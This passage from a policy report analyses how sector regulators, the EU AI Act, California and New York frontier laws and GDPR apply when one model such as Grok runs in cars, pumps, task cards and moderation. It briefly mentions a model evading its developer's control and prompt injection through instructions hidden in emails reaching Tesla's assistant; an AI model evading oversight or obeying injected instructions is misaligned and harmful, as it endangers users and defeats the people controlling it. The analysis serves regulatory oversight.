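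These regulators mostly don't examine AI used for office work. SpaceX has extended Grok from text chat to a voice assistant that answers Starlink customers' calls first and passes them to a human when necessary, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support*. The FAA has no reason to examine the assistant, although SpaceX holds FAA launch licences and the assistant may run on the same weights as the model that serves Tesla's drivers.

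The boundary is less clear when engineers use an office assistant to write code or test reports for something that needs certification. The FAA holds companies responsible for their evidence however they produce it, so its reviewers examine the report and not the assistant. In 2024 it also planned a policy asking applicants to disclose their use of AI in preparing documents. Disclosure would at least help reviewers decide where to look harder, but a single reversed finding in a fluent report would still be hard to catch.

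### Cars

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that a new model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things like brakes, airbags and lights. They don't need federal approval before selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy cars and test them, open investigations, and order a recall if a car fails a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The standards don't specify how well an AI system must drive or how accurately a voice assistant must answer. Some states add their own controls, such as California, which requires a permit before a company can run driverless cars on public roads.

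NHTSA's recall power extends well beyond driving functions. In December 2021 the agency opened an investigation into about 580,000 Teslas because people could play video games on the central screen while the car was moving, and within days Tesla agreed to block this. Two months later Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars over a feature that played sounds through an outside speaker, because it could drown out the warning noise that electric cars must make for pedestrians. Both features were exempt from review before release because Tesla intended them as entertainment, but NHTSA could still act once they created a risk.

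In the EU, a carmaker must obtain type approval for each model from a national authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the KBA in Germany, before selling it. The approval is valid throughout the EU. Organisations appointed by these authorities test the car and review the carmaker's documents. Many of the detailed requirements come from regulations that countries negotiate at the United Nations in Geneva. The EU, Britain and Japan apply these regulations, while the United States has its own standards.

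The UN rules on automation distinguish between systems by who is responsible for watching the road:

- Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible.
- Regulation 157 covers systems that take over in a motorway lane, at up to 130 km/h, and allow the driver to look away until the car asks for help.
- A broader regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026 and could not take effect before 2027. Its draft requires the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

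The EU also has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Britain runs a separate approval scheme, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require a self-driving car to have a specific authorisation and a company that is responsible for how it drives. The government aimed to bring the Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

All these rules depend on a boundary between driving and everything else a car's computer does. The usual boundary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its definition of the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but excludes choosing destinations and waypoints. By that definition, Grok is not driving when it sets a destination in a Tesla, even if the car then drives itself there.

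This is reasonable as long as the assistant does only what a passenger could do by typing an address. The driving system still decides when to turn and whether to stop, and it should handle a bad destination as it would a passenger's typing error. If a driver could tell the assistant to overtake a lorry and the car obeyed, the assistant would be helping to plan a manoeuvre, and its maker would need to include it in the evidence for the driving system. "Pull over here" is borderline because it sounds like a destination but may require an immediate decision about traffic. A single new permission could let an assistant take part in planning manoeuvres without any change to its weights.

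European authorities examine some aspects of an assistant even if it only talks. UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity requires the carmaker to manage risks from connected services and their suppliers, so a reviewer may ask whether an attacker could reach the brakes through the assistant. No comparable rule requires anyone to check that the assistant's answers are true. In the United States, NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on driver distraction are voluntary and deal with what drivers look at and touch.

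The illustrative carmaker's assistant could therefore reach drivers on both continents without any authority testing its answers. If it told drivers to tow a car in a way the manual forbids, NHTSA could treat the error as a safety defect. Recalls of cars whose printed manuals left out required safety information are a rough precedent. The agency would probably need several complaints before it saw a pattern, and the owners would have to realise that the assistant had misread the manual.

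NHTSA can order any person with relevant information to answer questions, and that would include the model's developer, xAI. It can also require makers of vehicle equipment to conduct recalls, and since 2016 it has taken the view that software can be equipment. It is much less certain whether that covers a model on a distant server. A recall would most likely go to the carmaker, which could comply by switching off the assistant in its own cars.

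### Medical devices

Medical device law gives intended use its most formal role. In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent from labels, advertising and the maker's conduct, so a disclaimer in small print doesn't by itself keep a product from being a device. A general chatbot that answers a question about drug doses isn't automatically a device, but an app that uses the same weights is one if the company advertises it as a way for patients to adjust their own doses.

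Neuralink's trial participant Bradford Smith wrote replies with the help of a chat app that used Grok. The app ran outside the implant, and nothing suggests that the FDA reviewed Grok as part of the trial. But the FDA could treat the same app as a medical device in its own right if Neuralink sold it as a communication aid for people who have lost their speech.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Most class II devices need clearance. To get it, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices, which include many implants, need premarket approval, usually with evidence from clinical trials. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a route called De Novo, and makers of later devices can then claim equivalence to that device.

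Infusion pumps are generally class II, and the FDA recommends that their makers submit a safety case. The guidance shown on the illustrative pump's screen is part of the pump, so the FDA would expect to review it. Adding the model to a pump already on sale would need a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety, and an instruction to restart after a blockage alarm clearly could. Reviewers would look at the hazard analysis, the software tests, the cybersecurity, and studies of whether patients understand the screen. They would have no reason to ask how the model moderates social media posts, even if the same defect had already appeared in that work.

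Some software for clinicians escapes this process. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

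In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. Under its earlier guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exclusion covers only advice to professionals, so it doesn't cover the pump, whose screen addresses patients. If the group moved the model to a nurse's tablet, where it suggested wording and displayed the original instruction beside it, that version might need no FDA review, even though the same weights would still drop a "not" once in 10,000 instructions. The difference is defensible if the nurse reads both texts. On a busy ward many nurses won't, and the law requires only that they be able to review the basis for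 the advice.

The FDA has no separate approval route for generative AI and applies its usual device definitions and classes. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, it asks makers to describe the model, its data, its performance and their plans for monitoring it. In November 2024, an FDA advisory committee considered two problems with generative AI that any pump maker would face. The range of possible outputs is too large to test completely, and a company that builds on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained it. Common ownership could make it easier for the pump maker to get that training information, but complete testing would still be impossible.

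EU medical device law uses the term "intended purpose" and has four device classes. Software that controls a device or influences its use takes at least that device's class, which for an infusion pump is usually IIb, the second highest. Before sale, a notified body, usually a private company that an EU government has authorised, must assess the device and the maker's quality system. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regime, including its rules for classifying software.

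In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency still accepts most devices with the EU's CE mark. The older British rules put much stand-alone software in the lowest class, where manufacturers assess their own products, but an infusion pump would not qualify for that class.

European reviewers can examine the model developer more directly than the FDA can. A notified body must audit the device maker unannounced at least once every five years, and it can extend those audits to the device maker's suppliers. The FDA's quality rule exempts companies that only make components. The agency relies on the pump maker to evaluate its suppliers, including affiliates, and then inspects the pump maker's records. If those records contain a one-page assurance from a sister company, an FDA inspector can cite the pump maker for poor purchasing controls, but would find it harder to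 obtain the developer's test results.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act require companies to assess and reduce the risks of their services and to keep records that a regulator can examine. No authority approves a moderation system before a platform uses it.

The strictest EU duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Each year they must assess how their service could spread illegal content or damage fundamental rights, elections or children's wellbeing. They must also do this before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This duty is part of the Commission's investigation of Grok on X. An independent auditor reviews the platforms' compliance. The Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, while national authorities oversee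 most of the duties on smaller platforms.

Other duties apply more widely and would be particularly useful against the illustrative group's fault. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation to make the decision. All but the smallest platforms must let users appeal, and may not leave the appeal entirely to software. They must also send their reasons for removals to a public database. If the model began removing posts that report threats, appeals would rise, and an outside researcher might notice the change before the platform did. Mechanics, drivers and pump patients have no similar protections, and most would have nothing to appeal because they would never learn that the text had lost a word.

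The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, focuses on illegal content and content that harms children. Services must assess these risks and reassess them before significantly changing their design or operation. They can follow Ofcom's codes of practice or show that other measures work equally well. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act puts less emphasis than EU law on preventing the wrongful removal of lawful posts, although companies must take freedom of expression into account.

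Whether Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a model also depends on the product around it. The Act covers services where users share content or search for it, so a chatbot that offers neither function could fall outside it. Grok's posts on X were covered because other users could see them, but a private conversation with the same model in another app might not have been. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

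The United States has no equivalent regulator. The Federal Communications Commission licenses broadcasters but does not supervise social networks, and the Supreme Court has treated platforms' choices about what to display as protected speech. Congress has acted on narrower problems, such as intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this. A platform that wrongly removed reports of threats would probably face no federal regulator over it.

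The intended use of a component matters much less under the European laws than in the other three sectors. X uses Grok for chat, recommendations and help with posts, and all of these belong in the same assessment of X's risks, although a model that only prepared X's accounts would fall outside it. The Commission can require explanations of a platform's algorithms and demand information from other companies that are likely to have it. Ofcom has similar powers to obtain information. Both can therefore question a model developer, but their orders concern the platform's service and would not affect the pump's software.

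### The illustrative group's four products

A group has some control over which rules apply because it writes its own product descriptions. It can present a tool as an aid to mechanics rather than a source of instructions, or address advice to nurses rather than patients. Sometimes the new description reflects a real change that makes the product safer, such as showing the nurse's original text on the screen. Regulators can look past a description that is plainly false. The FDA also considers the maker's conduct, and NHTSA needs only a safety defect to act. Both agencies are much more likely to look past a description after something has gone wrong.

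In the table, the weights and the dropped "not" are the same in every row.

| Product and intended use | Review before release | Powers after release | Route to the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cards for aircraft mechanics | Authorities approve the repair company and its procedures, and need not approve the model | The FAA, EU national authorities or the British CAA can inspect the company and suspend its approval | Mainly through the repair company |
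| Car assistant that answers from the owner's manual | None in the US; type approval in the EU and Britain covers the car and its cybersecurity, not the truth of the answers | NHTSA can order a recall; European authorities can require a fix for a serious risk | NHTSA can demand answers; European authorities work mainly through the carmaker |
| Patient guidance on an infusion pump | FDA clearance in the US; assessment by a notified body in the EU; Britain accepts most CE-marked devices | The FDA and European authorities can order a recall or withdrawal | The FDA checks the pump maker's supplier records; notified bodies can audit suppliers |
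| Moderation of users' posts | No outside approval; the largest platforms in the EU, and services under the British Act, must assess the risks of major changes themselves | The Commission, national authorities or Ofcom can investigate, fine and require changes; no general US regulator | The Commission and Ofcom can demand information |

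## What laws on frontier models add, and where they stop

Aviation, vehicle, device and media authorities have authority over a model developer mainly through products that use its model. The European Union has also regulated models themselves since August 2025, and California and New York have passed laws on the companies that train the largest models. SpaceX named all three laws as regulatory risks for xAI when it first filed to list its shares, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

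### The EU's duties on the model

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many systems. The Act applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. xAI therefore has to comply with the Act for Grok.

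All these developers must document the model for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also inform the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. This duty covers models used only within one business as well as those sold under contract, so the illustrative pump maker could claim the information from its sister company. The information would be fairly general, such as the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the formats it accepts and the kinds of data behind it. The developer doesn't have to measure how often the model gets a nurse's instructions wrong.

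Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and recent versions of Grok are almost certainly above that. The developer must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any systemic risks, track serious incidents and protect the weights. A sister company that fine-tunes the model rarely takes on these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines it generally becomes a model developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

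The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

It is doubtful whether the AI Office could use these powers against the fault that drops the word "not". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread through the companies that build on the model. The fault spreads that way and can injure people. But weak models drop words too, so the developer could argue that the fault is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission might reply that nobody would have put a weak model into all four products. The developer's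 argument probably fits the Act's wording better, although the Commission's reply more closely describes how the harm would happen.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four risks every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks but have much more discretion over those. xAI signed this chapter and declined the other two, on transparency and copyright. The transparency chapter commits signatories to answer requests from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. xAI still has a legal duty to inform those companies, but Tesla can't hold it to the 14-day deadline.

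### Which products the AI Act leaves to sector law

The AI Act also has rules for finished AI systems, the strictest of which apply to those it calls high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

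An annex to the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, so a high-risk AI system in a medical pump must satisfy both device law and the AI Act. Cars, trains, ships and drones are in Section B. Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly all of the high-risk rules and leaves similar requirements to each sector's own law.

Section B lists the EU's main aviation safety law only for drones and their equipment. For other aircraft, including airliners, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI come from that instruction. "Take into account" gives the Commission considerable freedom, and a requirement binds an airline only once it becomes an aviation rule.

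Because Article 2(2) exempts only high-risk systems, the AI Act barely applies to an AI system that controls a car's brakes, but it does cover a voice assistant that only chats. For the assistant, the Act requires little more than that drivers know they are talking to a machine. Neither the Act nor vehicle law requires anyone to check the assistant's answers.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

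The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The biggest change is a delay, mainly because the technical standards were late. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. If the pump maker sells its first pump of a given type before that date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until the design changes significantly. The amended text doesn't mention new weights on a developer's server, so the pump maker and its regulator could disagree about whether an update counts as a significant design change.

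Medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission had proposed in a separate bill in December 2025 to move them to Section B. Machinery did move to Section B. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties can be dropped because device law, or another Section A law, already protects people equally well. The pump may therefore face fewer overlapping duties by the time both laws apply to it.

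The new definition of a safety component now excludes AI that serves only for user assistance or convenience, but the European Parliament and Council added that a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. An instruction to restart a blocked pump clearly would, so the pump's screen text would count even if the maker described it as user assistance.

Another amendment partly restores what a company loses when it buys from its own group. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs. This duty already existed, but the Omnibus added fines for breaking it. The duty applies to "third party" suppliers, a term the Act doesn't define, so a sister company might argue that it isn't one. The duty doesn't cover carmakers' safety systems, because Article 2(2) exempts Section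 B products from it.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a company breaks the law if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the company never intended this use. The rule matters for Grok because SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy Mode" carries heightened risks, including potentially nonconsensual imagery. It also shows that lawmakers can apply one rule about a harmful output across products, at least when the harm is this easy to describe.

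### Whether a sister company counts as the same provider

National authorities normally supervise AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the models they run on. The original Article 75 made an exception when the same provider developed both the system and the model. The Act defines a provider as a single person or body, so a legally separate sister company would probably have fallen outside the exception. The Omnibus settled this by giving the AI Office exclusive power over systems from providers "forming part of the same undertaking" as the model's developer.

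A sister company therefore counts if it belongs to the same undertaking, but the Omnibus doesn't define "undertaking". In EU competition law, the term means a single economic unit, which can include several companies. When a parent owns all of a subsidiary, courts presume that the parent controls the subsidiary's behavior unless the parent proves otherwise. xAI and X should be one undertaking under that test, because SpaceX owns both.

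The Commission has already applied this reasoning to Musk under a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. In that decision, which US lawmakers released the following month, the European Commission (2026) treated X's main EU company, two holding companies and Musk together as "the provider of X". It had earlier extended its investigation to what it called the "Musk Group", meaning Musk and every company he directly or indirectly controls. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, traces the approach to competition cases and notes that it extends liability up the chain of ownership. Tesla was not among the companies the decision addressed.

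X.AI Holdings, one of the two holding companies, sued in February 2026 to annul the decision. It argues that the platform law never authorised the Commission to treat separate companies as one economic entity (EUR-Lex, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*, 2026). If the court agrees, Article 75 should be unaffected, since lawmakers wrote "undertaking" into it. The company also argues that the Commission failed to prove that Musk and the three companies are a single entity. If the Commission lost on that point, it would be more awkward for the AI Office, which would have to prove much the same thing about Tesla with a weaker case.

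Musk owns only about a fifth of Tesla, so the courts would not presume that he controls it. The Commission would need to show that, in practice, he decides how Tesla behaves. His position as chief executive is good evidence that he does, but the failed merger is evidence against it, because Tesla's independent directors negotiated with SpaceX for weeks and could not agree on a price.

The answer makes little difference for Tesla's cars. Article 75 leaves any system related to a product in the annex to national authorities, whoever owns the model, and the annex includes cars. The answer would matter for Macrohard, the planned office agent, if the two companies offered it in the EU. The AI Office is responsible for Grok on X either way, because the Omnibus also made the office responsible for every AI system built into a very large platform.

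The table applies these rules to the illustrative group, assuming that it is one undertaking and that its platform is very large.

| Product | High-risk rules in the AI Act | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The shared model | None; the separate duties on models apply | AI Office |
| Task cards for aircraft mechanics | Probably none | Probably the AI Office, since Section B covers only drones |
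| Car voice assistant | None if it is only a convenience | National authorities |
| Patient guidance on an infusion pump | Yes, from August 2028 | National authorities |
| Moderation of users' posts | Probably none | AI Office |

The AI Office thus supervises the model and the two products with the fewest duties, while national authorities supervise the pump and the car. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

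Within its own area, the AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order a company to explain its system, and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But it may use what it collects this way only to enforce the AI Act. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, authorities need the company's consent to use information from a platform investigation to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. If officials checking the platform's moderation system discovered that the model drops the word "not", they could act on it under the AI Act, but a vehicle authority could not use their file to order a fix under vehicle law.

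### California and New York

The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws count affiliates' revenue toward that total, so a high-revenue group can't avoid these duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under the same control.

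Affiliates matter only in measuring a developer's size. SpaceX earns far more than $500 million by itself, so xAI is a large developer whether or not Tesla counts as its affiliate. Neither law imposes duties on Tesla or X because of their links to xAI, or requires xAI to list the companies that use Grok.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and it must then follow that framework. California's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. First, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Second, the model must have contributed in one of three ways:

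- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acted with no meaningful human oversight and carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

If the dropped "not" leads a mechanic to release an airliner with loose bolts and 150 people die in the crash, the first part of the definition is met. The second almost certainly isn't, because the model didn't evade anyone's control, do anything resembling murder or help anyone build a weapon. A negligent error doesn't qualify, however many people it kills. The pump case wouldn't meet the first part either, because the pumps would harm patients one at a time.

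Both laws also cover models that a developer uses internally. The framework must address that use, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, every three months by default. This matters because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. But it is unclear whether a model that serves only sister companies is in internal use. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but neither defines a third party. If a sister company is a third party, the developer must publish a report on the model when it supplies it. If not, the public may learn nothing, though the state should still receive any summary. The question makes no practical difference for Grok, because xAI also offers it to the public.

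New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeat California's definitions almost word for word but add some supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may pass summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies, including, in principle, the federal agencies that oversee cars and aircraft. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

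Developers must also tell the New York office who owns them, although the rule isn't designed to map a corporate group. A private company has to name every owner with 5 per cent or more. If the parent is publicly traded, as SpaceX now is, the developer names only those who own at least half of it. xAI would list SpaceX on its form but might not list Musk, because he controls SpaceX through his votes and probably owns less than half of its shares. The form would also contain nothing about Tesla's cars.

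The office can, however, make rules requiring further reports if they would help safety and transparency. It could probably use that power, without a new law, to ask each developer which affiliates run its models and in what products.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override both state laws, and two drafts in 2026 would have partly done so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would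 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Congress does not appear to have passed either by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's law. California's law therefore remains in force, and New York's is due to take effect in January.

The two drafts would affect a group like Musk's very differently. Preemption alone could remove the internal-use summaries and leave little in their place. A power to block models would let a US authority stop a shared model in every product at once, which it cannot do now. The effect of that power would depend largely on whether "unsafe" included ordinary errors in a car or a pump, or only the disasters that California's law describes.

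### xAI's framework and its products

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, follows these laws closely. It covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice and cites the Code as its source. xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and says it will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

xAI's framework doesn't mention cars, aircraft or medical devices, although by the time it took effect, Grok had been in Tesla's cars for almost a year and could already set destinations. xAI reserves the right to assess other risks. It also lists "downstream providers", meaning companies that build on its models, among those who can report problems, so a Tesla engineer could presumably do so.

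One passage in xAI's framework could extend it to new products. xAI says it may run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points, including a new model version, a serious incident, or new uses or "integrations into xAI's systems" that materially increase risk. But "may" leaves xAI free to run none, and a Tesla is not obviously one of xAI's systems. In September 2026 Tesla connected the in-car assistant to drivers' outside accounts, which gave Grok a new way to cause harm if someone hid instructions in an email. The framework discusses attacks of that kind, so this was a natural time for a new evaluation, but nothing public shows whether xAI ran one.

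xAI's record gives some reason for doubt. The Information reported in September 2025 that xAI had broken its previous safety policy within weeks of publishing it, when it released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. Zach Stein-Perlman, head of the watchdog AI Lab Watch, which had spotted the violation, accused xAI of breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly". California's law did not yet apply, but a similar breach today could bring a fine.

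That gives a developer a reason to promise less. xAI's 2026 framework sets no numerical limit for any of its four risks, so an outsider would find it hard to show that a release had broken it. The framework also doesn't commit xAI to using independent evaluators, and its governance section names no person or committee who can stop a release. New York will require large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle outside assessment and governance, so xAI will probably have to expand these passages by January.

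Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI developer, also has sister companies in regulated industries. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that might undermine human control. It names specific capability levels at which stronger safeguards apply, so outsiders have more to check than they do with xAI. But it doesn't cover robotaxis, delivery drones or medical devices either. This omission seems to be normal for these documents, and the laws and the Code of Practice encourage it.

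### Whether sector law should cover product hazards

A good argument for the omission is that the danger of an error depends on the product. A dropped "not" is a nuisance at a help desk but can kill someone in a pump. The FDA already knows a great deal about pumps, which a model regulator would have to learn. Having two authorities examine the same screen would also take more of the pump maker's time and money, and each might assume that the other had checked the difficult part. The European Parliament and Council gave overlap as a reason for moving machinery to Section B.

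This argument is largely convincing for the pump. A model regulator would add little to the review that device law already requires, except perhaps access to the developer's own tests.

The argument is much weaker for the car's voice assistant and the mechanics' task cards, because no sector regulator is required to check the AI behind them. Covering their hazards under sector law would be a reform. It may be a sensible one, but NHTSA would need new standards and perhaps new staff. Until then, sector law leaves these hazards largely to the companies.

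It also doesn't address a fault in the shared weights. If the FDA orders a correction to the pump, the pump maker can add a filter that compares the screen text with the nurse's original. That makes the pump safe and completes the FDA's job, but the same weights keep producing faulty task cards. The aviation authority may find the problem too, but with one bad card every three weeks, it could easily go unnoticed until accident investigators find it.

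Laws on frontier models could help with this without setting any standards for pumps or aircraft. They could require a developer to list the regulated products that run on each version of its model, and to warn all the deploying companies when a fault in one product might affect the others. Maintaining the list would take some work, since xAI and Tesla change their software often, and the companies would probably want to keep parts of it confidential. But the list would be short for xAI's known products, and the developer is best placed to know which version each product uses.

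## What data the sister companies may share

A developer can warn its deploying companies about a fault only if it knows of one, and it often finds out because one of them sent it information. Three kinds of data move between companies that share a model:

- Operating data, such as social media posts or repair records, goes to the developer for training the next version.
- User data goes to the developer each time somebody asks the model something.
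- Safety information about failures should go to every company that runs the same weights.

The law restricts the sharing of training data most and safety information least. But the companies have a stronger commercial incentive to share training data, because more data can improve the model, while a fault report mostly brings work and bad publicity.

### Personal data within a group

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person and has no exemption for corporate groups. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller. If it gives the data to a sister company that will use them for its own purposes, each company needs a legal basis, just as two unrelated companies would.

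The GDPR's preamble accepts that companies in a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing data for internal administration, which is the closest the regulation comes to a group privilege. That could cover a joint payroll office but is unlikely to cover training a commercial model. Tesla and xAI may not form a group under the GDPR, which defines one as a controlling company and the companies it controls.

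Sharing data for training is the hardest to justify. Without consent, a company can generally reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one. A patient who lets a pump record alarms so that a nurse can respond would not expect the records to help train a chatbot. The developer also needs a legal basis, and AI companies often rely on their legitimate interests. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains in the glossary of its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that these companies must then show that they need the data and weigh their interest against people's rights, particularly children's. Health data need a further justification, usually explicit consent.

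The GDPR is more permissive about data sent when the model is used. A carmaker can hire the developer as a processor, which answers drivers' questions on the carmaker's instructions and may not use the questions for its own purposes. If the developer keeps the questions to train its own model, it becomes a controller and must pass the tests for training. Companies that jointly decide why and how data is processed are joint controllers. They must agree who informs drivers and who handles their requests. If both companies are responsible for harm to a driver, the driver can claim full compensation from either.

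A failure report often needs no personal data, and the GDPR doesn't apply to a report that contains none. If a report does contain personal data, preventing injuries is a much stronger reason for sharing it than improving a product.

Sending personal data to a US company such as xAI requires another step, usually a set of standard contract terms. A group can prepare these in advance, but drafting them after a fault appears could take weeks.

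Common ownership matters when a regulator sets a fine. The maximum for serious breaches is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and EU courts apply the percentage to the whole undertaking. Companies that count as separate businesses when they share data may therefore count as one when the fine for that sharing is calculated. In 2021 the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly because it had not properly told people what it shared with other Facebook companies.

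### The posts that trained Grok

X's public posts are the best-documented example of operating data used for training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU because X's European company is Irish. The Star's *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025) reports that the Commission asked a court in 2024 to restrict X's use of EU users' data for developing AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI training comes under DPC scrutiny* notes that X committed the same year to stop using EU data to train Grok.

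In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed EU users' public posts to train Grok. xAI had bought X two weeks earlier. The inquiry concerns X's Irish company, which controlled the posts, although xAI developed Grok.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry on 17 February 2026, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok and published on X without those people's consent. The regulator is examining whether X had a legal basis, built data protection into the product and carried out the required impact assessment. People in the images have rights under the GDPR even if they have never used X.

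Neither inquiry appears to have led to a decision by early December 2026, almost 20 months after the first began and almost 10 months after the second. The regulator could end either one with a fine or an order to stop the processing. SpaceX gave the February inquiry as an example of a risk that could make it lose access to some markets, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). It was unclear whether all of SpaceX or only xAI could lose access.

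Informal pressure has worked faster. X had been training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered while working for users. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had suspended this after the Irish regulator asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a POLITICO report. The suspension doesn't remove what existing models have already learned.

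On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could read. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). It prefers to settle these matters before a launch, through a voluntary process that it compares to a regulatory sandbox. That process depends on companies bringing their plans to the commission early.

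The first inquiry could also affect Tesla. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised companies that deploy another developer's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the Irish regulator found that Grok's training broke the law, Tesla would have to consider whether it could keep using the model in Europe, even though Tesla had nothing to do with the posts.

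### Conversations in a Tesla

When Tesla added Grok to its cars in July 2025, it told drivers that xAI would process their conversations securely. Tesla promised to anonymise the conversations and not link them to individual vehicles. *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests* (Mathews, 2025) pointed out that xAI's own privacy policy applied to the conversations and allowed xAI to share data with "related companies". X was already part of the same business as xAI, so drivers could not tell from these terms whether X might receive anything they said. Tesla had not updated its privacy policy to cover Grok, and neither company answered Mathews's questions. The terms may have changed since.

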